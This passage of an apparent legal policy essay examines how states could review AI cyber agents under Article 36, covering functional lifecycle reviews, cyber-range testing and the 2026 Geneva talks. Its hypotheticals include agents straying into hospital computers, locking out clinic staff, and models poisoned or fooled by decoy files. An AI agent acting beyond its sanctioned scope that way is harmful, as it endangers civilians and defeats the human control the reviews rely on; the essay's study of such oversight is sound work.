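Many operations do not get a weapons review because their effects fall short of an "attack". Copying files falls short, and some deliberate disruption may too. The NCF, which conducts operations daily, has found that it often achieves most by making an adversary's systems work badly over time, though it keeps destructive operations as an option. Its statement does not mention weapons reviews. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to see the operations that a state conducts most often.

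Other operations miss a review because of who conducts them. The American review requirement binds the military departments, so it does not apply to a company working for the Justice Department, and neither do the duties in sections 395 and 396. A police force that disables a criminal's server is not preparing for war, and its lawyers would have little reason to think of Article 36.

Defensive operations inside a government's own network are the easiest to approve. An agent that deletes an intruder's program from its owner's computers touches nobody else's property, and the owner's standing authority over the network is normally enough. Military lawyers still consider defensive tools. Davis, in the *Air Force Cyber Law Primer*, covers legal reviews of cyber capabilities in the chapter on defensive operations. If the agent follows the intruder out of the network, its operators need the same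 kind of approval as for any other operation abroad.

There is a good argument for leaving this gap open. Weapons reviews mainly test a tool against the law of armed conflict, most of which does not apply in peacetime. A British warrant or a Japanese commission's approval may check a peacetime operation more strictly than a weapons review would. A program that only copies files is also harmless enough, because it contains no instructions for doing anything else.

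An agent with a command line can usually delete files as easily as it copies them, and its instructions may be all that determines which it does. If a state classifies agents by intended use, as section 396 does, an agent meant for spying never counts as a weapon, and no reviewer examines how often it damages the machines it enters. The official approving the operation then has to request that evidence. In the United States, the defence act for 2026 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, which may eventually provide some of it. Until the official has such results for the configuration she is asked to approve, a low rating for collateral effects is mostly a guess.

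## The case that existing reviews can cover AI agents

Some lawyers who have studied weapons reviews closely think that states already have the legal means to deal with AI agents. They argue that a competent reviewer can apply the present rules to an agent and reach a sound decision to approve it, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Natalia Jevglevskaja relies mainly on the wording of Article 36, Russell Buchan on what a commander can learn from a review, and Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano on experience with cyber weapons.

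### A broad rule with no fixed procedure

Article 36 does not name any technology. In her 2021 book, Jevglevskaja considers it "sufficiently broad to cover a wide range of emerging military technology". She also sees an advantage in the article not prescribing a form of review, because each state can design a process that suits its own organisation. But in the chapter *Interpretation of Article 36*, she argues that a state which regularly develops or buys weapons must have some coherent way to check them.

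The freedom to choose a review process is useful because no single process would suit every agent. A navy that buys a finished agent could comply by sending it to a central committee, while a cyber unit that adapts its agent every few weeks could do so by keeping a lawyer and an engineer on its own staff. Jevglevskaja found at least twenty states with some review process, slightly more than the estimate Buchan repeats.

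She also thinks new technology is likely to merge Article 36 with Article 82, which obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Reviewing an agent and advising on a particular operation would then be parts of the same job. That would suit an agent whose route through a network becomes visible only once it starts work.

Jevglevskaja claims that Article 36 is broad enough to cover AI agents, but reviewers may still not know how to review one. In another chapter, *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities* (2021), she lists several questions that remain open, including how to bring targeting law into a review and when test results can usefully inform it.

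She also concedes that if states interpret "attack" narrowly, some cyber tools will escape review however much harm they do. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Rain Liivoja lists the interpretations that states and experts now support. The narrowest requires injury or physical damage. Broader ones also count a loss of function that forces the owner to replace parts, any disabling of the target system, or the destruction of data. He reports that Ukraine recently endorsed a combination of the two narrowest. If an agent wiped a fuel depot's records but left its computers working, that would count as an attack only under the broadest interpretation.

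### Advice for the commander

Buchan calls the review a "dyadic process", in which the reviewer works out the legal limits on a system and explains them to the commander who will use it. He applies this to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected militants to their homes. He says the reviewer should warn commanders that strikes on homes risk excessive civilian harm, and require a careful estimate of that harm before each strike. The reviewer should also tell them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive weapon. The commander, knowing what to check, still decides on each strike.

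A review of the agent sent to disable the radar server could work the same way. If tests showed that the agent often mistook shared computers for purely military ones, the reviewer could require a person to confirm each machine before the agent disabled it.

Buchan's account of what states must review is also broad enough to include AI agents. He asks whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon, a test that the Netherlands and Switzerland use. He treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain of steps leads from identifying a missile to intercepting it. On the same reasoning, a review of an agent would cover its model, instructions and tools as well as the program that disables the server. This would answer the objection that the agent is only a delivery platform.

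Buchan expects only a light review when a state first studies a system, and a more intensive one during development. If a state develops surveillance software for its police, it must review the software once it decides that the software would be useful in war. Buchan also requires a new review after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can pursue attackers into their networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be a material change. He therefore rejects the view that states must review AI systems continuously.

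Buchan thinks reviewers should also apply human rights law, but Jevglevskaja doubts it would add much to the protection that the law of armed conflict already gives. Some lawyers also treat the Martens Clause as a separate test that every weapon must pass. The clause is a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies, and such a test could rule out many systems that choose human targets by themselves. Buchan thinks state practice does not support a separate test, and would use the clause only to interpret other rules.

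### What cyber practice offers

In their Lieber Institute article, Vestner and Borgesano argue that lawyers who review cyber weapons have already faced many of the problems that AI raises. Cyber tools change often, their legal status is frequently unclear, and their effects are hard to reproduce in tests. Vestner and Borgesano suggest three practices that reviewers could carry over to AI.

Lawyers repeat iterative reviews when a tool or its surroundings change, if necessary during hostilities. To decide when a new review is needed, Vestner and Borgesano follow the Tallinn Manual, which calls for one after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that don't alter the tool's operational effects. They acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

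Operational legal reviews examine a tool in connection with its use in operations. Experts proposed them partly because states disagree about what a cyber weapon is and when an armed conflict begins. They would suit an agent that copies files one week and disables servers the next, because the lawyer would not first have to decide whether the agent is a weapon.

A cyber range is a simulated network where forces train and test. Engineers could put a mock hospital computer between an agent and its target, run the agent several hundred times, and count how often it goes through that computer. This would give the reviewer a measured rate, although Vestner and Borgesano warn that a simulation rarely matches a real network.

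Existing rules can also apply to new software. A cyber device that does harm when somebody performs an apparently innocent act may be a booby trap, in which case the treaty restrictions on booby traps would apply. A reviewer would therefore want to know whether an agent might leave behind a program that wrecks a machine when the user opens an ordinary file.

The evidence that existing reviews can cover AI agents consists mostly of manuals, proposals and published national positions, because governments keep the reviews secret. It shows that lawyers have thought about the problems these agents raise, but not how well the review practices work.

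### The argument step by step

None of these lawyers sets out the whole argument in a single chain, but together they support something like this:

1. An AI agent is software.
2. Software is not unlawful by nature.
3. Most of the legal risk therefore lies in how forces use the agent.
4. Conditions of use and operational approval control how forces use it.
5. A state can therefore lawfully approve an agent for a narrow enough use.

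Goussac and Liivoja do not think reviews are enough by themselves, but their Lieber Institute article gives some support to step 1. They observe that people call a technique AI until it does something useful and then call it "simply software". Armed forces have used software for decades without much worry about whether it was legal. The law also stays the same whatever the technique is called. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) call the law "technology-agnostic". They cite a UN General Assembly resolution from December 2024, passed by 159 votes to 2, which affirms that international law applies to military AI.

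But AI agents differ from ordinary software in a legally important way. Sari and Evans point out that AI systems, unlike typical conventional weapons, can make determinations that people used to make, such as whether an object is a military objective. People who delegate such a task keep the legal duty that goes with it.

Step 2 does not hold for every program, but it is a fairly safe assumption for an agent that its operators can direct at a named server.

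Some participants at a November 2025 workshop of scholars supported Step 3, according to Klaudia Klonowska's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2026). They argued that AI makes cyber operations larger and harder to detect but does not change the kinds of effect those operations can have. For example, disabling a radar server has the same effect whether a person or an agent does it. They concluded that existing law is generally sufficient. Others replied that AI is changing too quickly for anyone to be confident about this.

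The conclusion in step 5 is almost impossible to deny, because one can always define the use more narrowly. An agent that is allowed to delete only one named program from its owner's computers raises hardly any legal problems. The legal difficulty grows as the permitted use widens. The Australian Army Research Centre considers automatic "hack-backs" into other states much less straightforward than defence at home, because the system would have to make complex legal and factual assessments and a mistake could escalate a conflict.

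A reviewer could therefore approve a defensive agent that stays within its owner's network, and the agent would still be useful. It is less clear that such a limit would work for the radar operation, where a complete list of permitted machines, like the one Japan's commission might approve, would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### Human operators also make mistakes

The alternative to an agent is usually a team of people, who also misread networks and break the wrong machine. The legal standard for them is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, not perfection. If an agent made fewer such mistakes than a trained team, it would be odd for a reviewer to reject the agent and let the team proceed.

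Jevglevskaja notes that autonomy in weapons may allow militaries to use force "in a more discriminating manner", which would help them comply with the law. An agent does not get tired or bored, and it can check every address against a list of protected ones.

The fact that human operators also make mistakes is a good reason not to demand perfection from agents, but it does not show that any particular agent meets the human standard. Governments do not appear to publish how often their own cyber operators enter the wrong computer, so outsiders have no figure to compare with an agent's error rate. An agent's errors may also accumulate differently from a person's, because a flaw in a model can recur in every copy that a force runs.

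### Whether the conditions will hold

The argument depends most on step 4. Traditional conditions tell people what to do. If a reviewer says that forces may not fire a mortar into a town, the forces are responsible for obeying, and a commander who ignores the rule can face trial. Some conditions for an agent work the same way, such as a rule that the commander may launch it only in wartime. But a condition that the agent must stay out of civilian computers has to control what the agent does. If it fails, civilians may be harmed even if the commander follows the review.

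Lawyers have sometimes left the unpredictability of AI to engineers. In an earlier article, also called *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), Vestner and Altea Rossi said that technical verification and validation, which normally come before the legal review, must deal with it. They recognized that this would change the lawyer's job, because engineers would have to turn legal rules into specifications that the system can follow, merging the legal and technical assessments. Whether the agent respects a limit would then be part of the legal question.

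Buchan replies that a reviewer need not assume that conditions will hold. He says they might fail because developers trained the system on data unlike the battlefield, because it goes on learning after the tests, or because an enemy tampers with it or disguises a civilian object as a target. In his view, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict the system to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control at all times. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may find that forces cannot lawfully use it.

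A second reply concerns what happens after approval. The panel that Bobenrieth describes in *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* held that people who use AI in cyber operations must plan for machine error earlier, more often and more thoroughly. Commanders must watch for signs of unintended behavior and judge in real time whether using the system is still lawful. The panel considered the law adequate but was unsure whether states would build careful enough processes around it.

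Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that supply contracts should oblige manufacturers to accept repeated reviews and make the changes reviewers require. An armed force that bought an AI agent on these terms could require the manufacturer to fix it after a bad test result.

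These replies make the position consistent but more modest. A procedure that can refuse an agent is adequate even if every agent fails, so existing reviews could cover agents without approving any for a cyber unit to use. The procedure also relies on reviewers and commanders recognising when the evidence is too weak. Klonowska reports the workshop's concern that a commander acting in good faith may struggle to judge whether relying on such a system is reasonable, because the available tests often cannot provide much more certainty. A reviewer who applied Buchan's burden of proof in that situation would have to refuse the agent or keep a person in direct control of it, even if the unit wanted to let it run alone.

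## The case for reviewing an agent throughout its life

Like Buchan, Damian Copeland thinks states can review autonomous systems under Article 36, but he expects that reviewers will have to change how they work. He wants them to examine each targeting task the software takes over from a person, and to keep examining it from early design until the system leaves service.

### The functional approach

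In his Lieber Institute article, Copeland keeps the traditional steps, which are much like those in Scenario 10, and adds a "functional review" of only the software and its ability to perform targeting tasks lawfully. This review can come before the other steps, or after them if a force is adding AI to a weapon it already has.

The reviewer first lists the system's functions and picks out those that targeting law regulates. These would include deciding whether a vehicle is a tank, but usually not steering a drone around a hill. For each regulated function, the reviewer identifies the rule that a person doing the same job would have to follow, the standard of compliance the system must meet, and the places where forces will use it. Engineers supply performance data and test the function in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer also decides how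 much human control the function needs and confirms which people are responsible for it.

The results may differ between situations. A lawyer might accept an agent's ability to recognise a radar server in a network that only the military uses, but reject it in one that the military shares with a town.

A functional review also avoids some arguments about definitions. Goussac and Liivoja warn that a legalistic debate over whether a capability is "new" or a "weapon" can make reviews less useful. They would ask instead whether international law regulates any of the capability's functions. That test would cover an agent that only maps a network for later use, which some states might not classify as a weapon.

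Copeland proposes reviewing the system in three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, they decide whether forces may use the system in armed conflict, and in the governance stage they monitor it in service. In 2024 he reported that Australia had added a functional review to its internal guide and would test it for 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended by March 2026.

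### What Tattersall and Copeland would examine

Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer, and Copeland worked out what this would mean for cyber tools in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). They propose a review in nine parts, most of which resemble the Scenario 10 review. The biggest change concerns an assumption behind ordinary reviews.

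When a lawyer reviews a rifle, she presumes that soldiers will fire it lawfully, because they have their own legal duties. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails once software carries out part of the targeting. The reviewer must then examine how the software will be used as well as the software itself, including whether the software can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions wherever its expected tasks involve them.

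Legal review would normally cover only the steps of a cyber operation that form part of the attack, not every line of code. An operation runs through several steps, from choosing a target and getting into its network to causing the effect and getting out. The first break-in would usually fall outside review, but the search for the target inside the network would probably fall within it. The code's purpose also matters, because code that erases a target's operating system may closely resemble code that a tool uses to erase itself afterwards, and only the former might need review.

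States could review everything integral to the tool's expected use, only the parts that directly enable an attack, every part that involves a legal obligation, or, as the aviation industry does, whatever could cause serious harm if it failed. The last option would suit an AI agent best. One model usually chooses both the route through a network and the target, so a reviewer can't easily review the two separately. A clumsy break-in can also damage a civilian computer long before any attack begins.

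Sometimes the reviewer cannot know in advance which code will do the damage, because the software chooses it during the operation. Tattersall and Copeland would then review the effects, as long as they are predictable or the force can limit them. If neither is true, the state should expect to restrict or prohibit the tool.

### The evidence they would ask for

Legal standards such as a commander's reasonable belief are hard to put into software, so Tattersall and Copeland would have the state first set a performance standard that engineers can measure, such as 98 or 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective. They think the legal minimum is the same for software as for people, though they admit this is contentious, and they expect states to demand more from software for now.

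The output of an agent built on a language model may include a claim of 99 per cent certainty, but the model generates that figure as text, like the rest of its output. Engineers would have to compare many such claims with the right answers before a lawyer could rely on them.

The tests would then bring the tool closer to real conditions in stages:

1. Engineers check the parts of the code that apply legal rules, along with any training data.
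2. They run the tool against an isolated copy of the target.
3. They move it to a cyber range and introduce outside influences under controlled conditions.
4. For important targets, they connect the range to a scale model of the physical equipment.
5. If it is possible and appropriate, they test parts of the tool in a live environment, probably without the part that does the damage.

A tool that fails can be reprogrammed or retrained, or the state can narrow its expected use. The reviewer does not have to wait for all five stages if earlier results are good enough.

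The chapter predates agents built on large language models, and its first stage fits them poorly because they have no section of code that contains the rule of distinction. When reviewers cannot examine the code, Tattersall and Copeland suggest relying on test results with stricter statistical requirements, asking the developer for assurances, or using software to conduct the code review. Dutch reviewers, who never accept a manufacturer's assurance, would have to depend mostly on the tests.

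The chapter also assumes that states build most cyber tools for one operation and then discard them. A unit would probably reuse an AI agent many times, so the later parts of the scheme matter more. Lawyers would review the tool during development, preferably more than once. If the force trained it further, they would check the new results. Once it was in service, they would compare what it did in operations with what the tests had predicted. Each approval would state whether the tool needed another review, what would trigger it, and who would have authority over it.

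Reviewing an agent may also raise two questions that would rarely come up with a conventional weapon. First, a state has to decide whether code left on other computers counts as an effect of the weapon. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, also left its code on thousands of other computers. Second, if a state classifies an agent as a weapon, its reviewer would need to consider whether the law of neutrality lets the agent travel through a rented computer in a neutral country. A 1907 treaty forbids states at war from moving munitions across neutral territory but arguably lets their communications pass through.

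### Breaking down an order

Suppose a unit already has access to one computer in an enemy headquarters and tells an agent to find the command server, which sends orders to the air-defence batteries. The agent must report which machine it is, and another program will disable it. A reviewer could break the order down like this:

| Function | Rule that would bind a person | Test question |
|---|---|---|
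| Map the network | Constant care to spare civilians | Does the scan crash or slow any machine? |
| Enter machines on the way | Constant care, and the special protection of hospitals | If a hospital's computer offers the easiest route, how often does the agent take it? |
| Identify the command server | Distinction, and the duty to verify targets | If a civilian server runs the same software, how often does the agent choose it? |
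| Find out what else uses the server | Proportionality and precautions | Does the agent report an ambulance dispatch program on the same computer? |
| Notice changes before the attack | The duty to cancel or suspend an attack | If the headquarters switches to another server, does the agent withdraw its report? |

Engineers can answer these questions with numbers from tests. If the agent avoided the hospital's computer in all 300 test runs, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it would enter such a computer in less than about 1 per cent of runs in networks like the simulated one. The state would then have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

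The answers would also show where a person is needed. The agent might reliably find the ambulance program, but Tattersall and Copeland wrote in 2021 that no algorithm could weigh proportionality as people do. The reviewer could let the agent collect the facts and leave the weighing to the commander. The reviewer could also restrict the agent to networks where civilians face little or no risk, so that proportionality would rarely need to be weighed.

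A serious weakness of the table is that it contains only functions the reviewer thought of. A missile's designers can list everything it does, but an agent with a command line might do something nobody tested for, such as resetting an administrator's password to get into a machine and locking out a clinic's staff. A functional review of an agent therefore works best if technical limits first reduce what the agent can do, because without them the list is never complete.

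### What governments have compared

In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) considered reviews critical if states did them properly, but noted that no standard method existed. Australia has since convened three expert meetings on the subject.

Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024) describes the preparation for the first meeting, held in Sydney in March 2023. A study of a decade of written submissions to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons found that positions on legal reviews had hardly developed. The study condensed these positions into 18 points, which the meeting expanded into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice". Participants found it hard to say where a review ends and operational legal advice begins, because an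 autonomous system's surroundings can change while forces are using it.

The UN group agreed on something close to a functional review that year. According to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, the group said in its consensus report that reviews should consider technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of targets. It added "as appropriate", which leaves each state a lot of freedom.

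*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) lists the eight states at the second meeting, in Sydney in April 2024: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia, which have both told the UN group that they review weapons, did not take part. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Geneva meeting in 2025 also covered work by the ICRC, academics and civil society to support national reviews. The meetings are good evidence that some governments will compare procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures work, since officials can describe how they review a system without revealing what they decided.

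Copeland, Goussac, Jevglevskaja, Liivoja, Sanders and Renato Wolf have also prepared a guide called *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. Goussac and Liivoja described it as forthcoming in August 2025, and it had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. In their preview, they note that buying some AI systems is more like buying a service than goods, because the supplier keeps changing the product. They advise states to plan how to get test data from manufacturers, since contracts and trade secrets can make the data hard to obtain.

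The ICRC took up a harder version of this problem in Kyiv on 15 April 2026, at an exchange between legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts. The participants discussed weapons that many different groups develop and modify, including some groups that have not traditionally made weapons (HLS PILAC, 2026). Such systems may never reach a final version for a central committee to review. Dustin Lewis, research director of HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, argued that human decision-makers must still carry out the legal obligations when they use AI. He wants states to spell out how people do this in practice for each obligation. His proposal suggests a useful addition to the table above, a column naming the person who relies on each of the agent's answers.

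### Engineering, delay and cost

A lawyer who reviews an agent this way has to judge whether a simulated network resembles the real one and whether 300 test runs are enough, which are largely engineering questions. Tattersall and Copeland admit that their approach would make reviews longer, more complex and more expensive, but they add that much of the work belongs in ordinary testing and military exercises anyway.

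Copeland proposes involving several disciplines and raising the legal questions earlier. If a lawyer tells the designers at the start that the agent must stop and ask whenever two machines match the description of its target, they can easily build that in. If the lawyer discovers only in the final review that the agent doesn't do this, the lawyer may have to reject or delay it. The proposal is convincing when a state commissions its own agent, but less so when a unit builds one on a commercial model, which the unit cannot redesign and the company may update for its own reasons. In that case, lawyers can influence only the agent's instructions, tools, credentials and technical limits.

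Urgent updates are a more difficult problem. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough consider an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Forces may need to update the software within hours. Under Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the earlier legal opinion, and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this arrangement "a single point of failure".

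They suggest letting unit lawyers write the first review, or having the central office approve a base system and lawyers in the field approve modifications. They also propose a board that could fast-track urgent cases. Approving a base system centrally would suit cyber agents best if the central office also supplied tests for the unit to rerun after each modification. Without those tests, a lawyer in the field would have the authority to approve a change but, as Buchan feared, little technical basis for doing so.

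Building and maintaining the tests takes money and specialists. Sri Lanka supports legal reviews, but the Sri Lanka Mission (2023) told the UN group that reviewing autonomous weapons would require "considerable human and financial resources". A state that buys a finished agent from abroad may lack both the engineers to test it and the access to change it.

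## The case that national reviews are not enough

Copeland responds to the weaknesses of legal reviews by proposing better ones. Goussac and Liivoja, who worked with him on the forthcoming guide to good practice, also want better reviews, but they argue in their July 2026 article that even very good ones would leave the main questions about military AI open. The ICRC and several campaign groups take a harder line on autonomous weapons, holding that nobody should approve a weapon if its users cannot foresee what it will do.

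### Four features that weaken a review

Goussac and Liivoja first argue that AI is a set of techniques that armed forces use for many jobs, so a reviewer may need to know far more law than the rules on weapons and attacks. Suppose hackers black out part of a country's power grid and its defence ministry sends an agent to trace them. The agent reports that the attack came from a neighbour's military network. If the government strikes back on that evidence, the law on self-defence applies. If the agent read private emails to find the answer, human rights law may apply too. A reviewer who looked only at what the agent could damage would miss both issues.

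Iterative development is another problem, because an ordinary review takes place at one point and assumes that the weapon will stay the same afterwards. Suppose a unit tests an agent in March, and the agent stops and asks for help when it meets a machine it can't identify. In May the supplier replaces the underlying model, and the agent now logs in to such machines and looks around. Nobody in the unit has changed anything, and it is unclear whether the unit now has a "new" weapon.

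Goussac and Liivoja share several of Buchan's worries about reliability. Models are opaque, so engineers can read every command an agent issued and still not know why it picked a particular machine. Models are also brittle, so an agent that does well on a practice network where computers have descriptive names may do badly on one where the administrator has only numbered them. An enemy can also tamper with a model. Goussac and Liivoja give the example of manipulated training data that makes a model misclassify targets in ways ordinary tests don't reveal. In a network, a defender could try something simpler, such as leaving a false inventory file that lists the town's ambulance computer as the radar server.

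The fourth feature is the role of industry. The company that trained the model usually knows more about its faults than the state does, and fear of liability may keep it quiet. If the state, in turn, has to keep secret which network it plans to attack, the company's engineers can't tell whether their tests resemble that network. The state still has a duty to review the agent but may lack the means to do so.

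The four features do not affect every agent equally. A unit that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can freeze the version, which removes most of the second problem and some of the fourth, but the unit still won't know what the developers trained the model on. Reliability looks like the hardest of the four for network agents, because no contract or change of procedure makes an opaque model easier to predict.

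### What a procedure cannot decide

Goussac and Liivoja's main argument would hold even if reviewers had all the information they wanted. A review applies existing law to a particular tool without creating new law, and a review inside one government does nothing to persuade other governments to interpret the law the same way.

Suppose three allies test the same agent on the same simulated network, and all three find that it enters a hospital's computer in one run out of 200. The first approves it, the second approves it only if a person confirms each new machine, and the third refuses. Each country's lawyers may have done their jobs properly, since no rule says what rate is tolerable and governments disagree about which kinds of harm to a computer count as an attack. Austria made a similar complaint to a UN meeting in September 2026. Its delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches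 and interpretations" that could undermine international law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

One can reply that the law of armed conflict has always relied on open standards. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive", and commanders have to decide anyway. Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies fully, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

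This reply is weaker for agents than for bombs. When an army destroys a house, other people can see the result and argue about whether the attack was lawful, and over time their arguments help clarify what "excessive" means. Outsiders rarely see an agent's error rate, so they have little evidence for such arguments. Goussac and Liivoja think reviews can help, because the lawyers and engineers who conduct them gain the practical experience that states would need to write sensible standards.

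They also prefer to base reviews on the duty in common Article 1 to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. That duty is not limited to "new" weapons or to the time before use, so it fits an agent that changes in service, or one that nobody classifies as a weapon, better than Article 36 does.

### Refusing what nobody can foresee

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states expressly prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. Its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), calls on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

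Buchan would also let a reviewer refuse an unpredictable system, but would have each state's reviewers set the standard. The ICRC wants a shared rule that would bar reviewers from approving an agent if they could not say what it would do.

The ICRC probably did not write its recommendation with cyber agents in mind. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention, typically when sensor data match a target profile, which sounds like a drone or a mine. But in a 2019 paper on military AI, the ICRC said that some automated cyber systems might be called digital autonomous weapons and could raise similar questions about human control. The reasoning behind the recommendation applies to cyber agents more easily than its wording does.

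Campaign groups differ on how broadly to define autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, told governments in March that their draft rules should become legally binding. In September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), it asked for a ban on systems that forces cannot use under the required measures of human control. It also called the draft's description of autonomous weapons adequate. That description concerns systems that kill, so the ban would probably not cover most cyber agents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has taken a broader view. Conn (2016), writing for the institute, counts cyber among the domains in which a weapon can be autonomous.

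Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score a cyber tool from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The score a tool needs rises with the chance that its target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that chance is 85 per cent and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. None of the eleven state cyber operations they examined scored above 0.66.

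They chose the weights themselves and describe them as illustrative, so the exact figures mean little. The formula also gives an odd result when the target is certainly military. The required score falls to 0.28, so a tool that nobody understood or could predict would pass if its operators could always stop it. The radar server is such a target, but if the reviewer also counts every machine the agent might disable on the way, the hospital's computer determines the required score and the agent almost certainly fails.

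How much the ICRC's rule would forbid depends on what the user must foresee. Nobody in the Geneva debate seems to want perfect foresight. Turkey said that no complex system, including a human operator, could guarantee it. Pakistan wanted to keep a requirement of predictability but said it was not seeking absolute predictability. Switzerland asked how a force could comply with the law if it could not anticipate a system's effects.

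If the user must foresee only the effects, the agent's route matters less. Suppose a filter confines an agent to ten addresses that all belong to the air-defence post, and the agent cannot erase disks. Its commander doesn't know which of the ten it will enter first, but she knows that the worst outcome is ten military computers out of action for a while. She could not foresee the worst outcome for an agent that has to find its own way there across the internet. On this reading, a ban on unforeseeable effects would allow many defensive agents but very few offensive ones.

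### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a future instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 governments that considered this work a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final text incomplete but sufficient for negotiations.

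The treaty's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. Early on 21 November, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. Experts have two years to draft it. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

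The passages on legal reviews were among those disputed. The *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the expert group (GGE on LAWS), said that states "should" review autonomous weapons, in wording close to Article 36, and encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily. It also called for a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. That rule would cover the supplier's update in May if the update changed which machines the agent attacked.

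By September 2026 the draft used the word "must", and several governments resisted. The United States said it could not accept the part on modified systems. Russia called part of the same passage redundant and asked to delete it. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, objected to wording taken from the protocol. Ukraine defended the passage and called weapons reviews an "emerging standard of international law", according to a United Nations transcript. On the closing day the text still covered legal reviews, but Turkey put on record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. If other governments read the text the same way, it will add little for states that now have no duty to review weapons.

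### Does the text cover software in networks?

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". An agent that switches off a radar server would normally fall outside this description because stopping a server does not usually kill anyone. States also disagree about whether code is a weapon at all. The December 2025 draft was broader. Its main description did not mention loss of life, and the draft stated that a system was not excluded merely because it could be used only to damage objects.

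Some agents might still qualify. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded on the closing day that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. An agent that could reach the controls of a chemical plant might be capable of killing people even if its orders were to copy files. Whether it qualified could then depend on which network its operators connected it to.

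In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording may also cover things that are not weapons themselves but can feed information to an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. An agent that located an enemy command server and passed its position to an autonomous missile could be part of the weapon, but it probably would not be if it passed the position to an officer who chose whether to fire. SIPRI reads an earlier draft as excluding such decision-support software.

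This uncertain coverage is not new. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard found that diplomats discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate forums with almost no overlap in participants. The autonomous weapons talks were fairly open and paid particular attention to Article 36. The cyber groups had 15 to 25 member states, met in private and did not discuss Article 36. Different sections of each foreign ministry usually followed the two subjects.

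Vignard also explains why the American directive on autonomous weapons leaves out cyber tools. People familiar with its drafting told her institute that including them would have delayed a policy the Pentagon urgently needed for robots. So the exclusion was not based on a judgement that autonomy is safer in networks.

### Secrecy, verification and rivals

Any international rule on cyber agents would be hard to verify. An agent is a set of files that a state can copy, hide or delete in minutes, which makes agents harder to count than missiles. Showing an agent to inspectors could also reveal the software flaws it exploits, and the state could no longer use those flaws once other countries fixed them. Nayak and colleagues note that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

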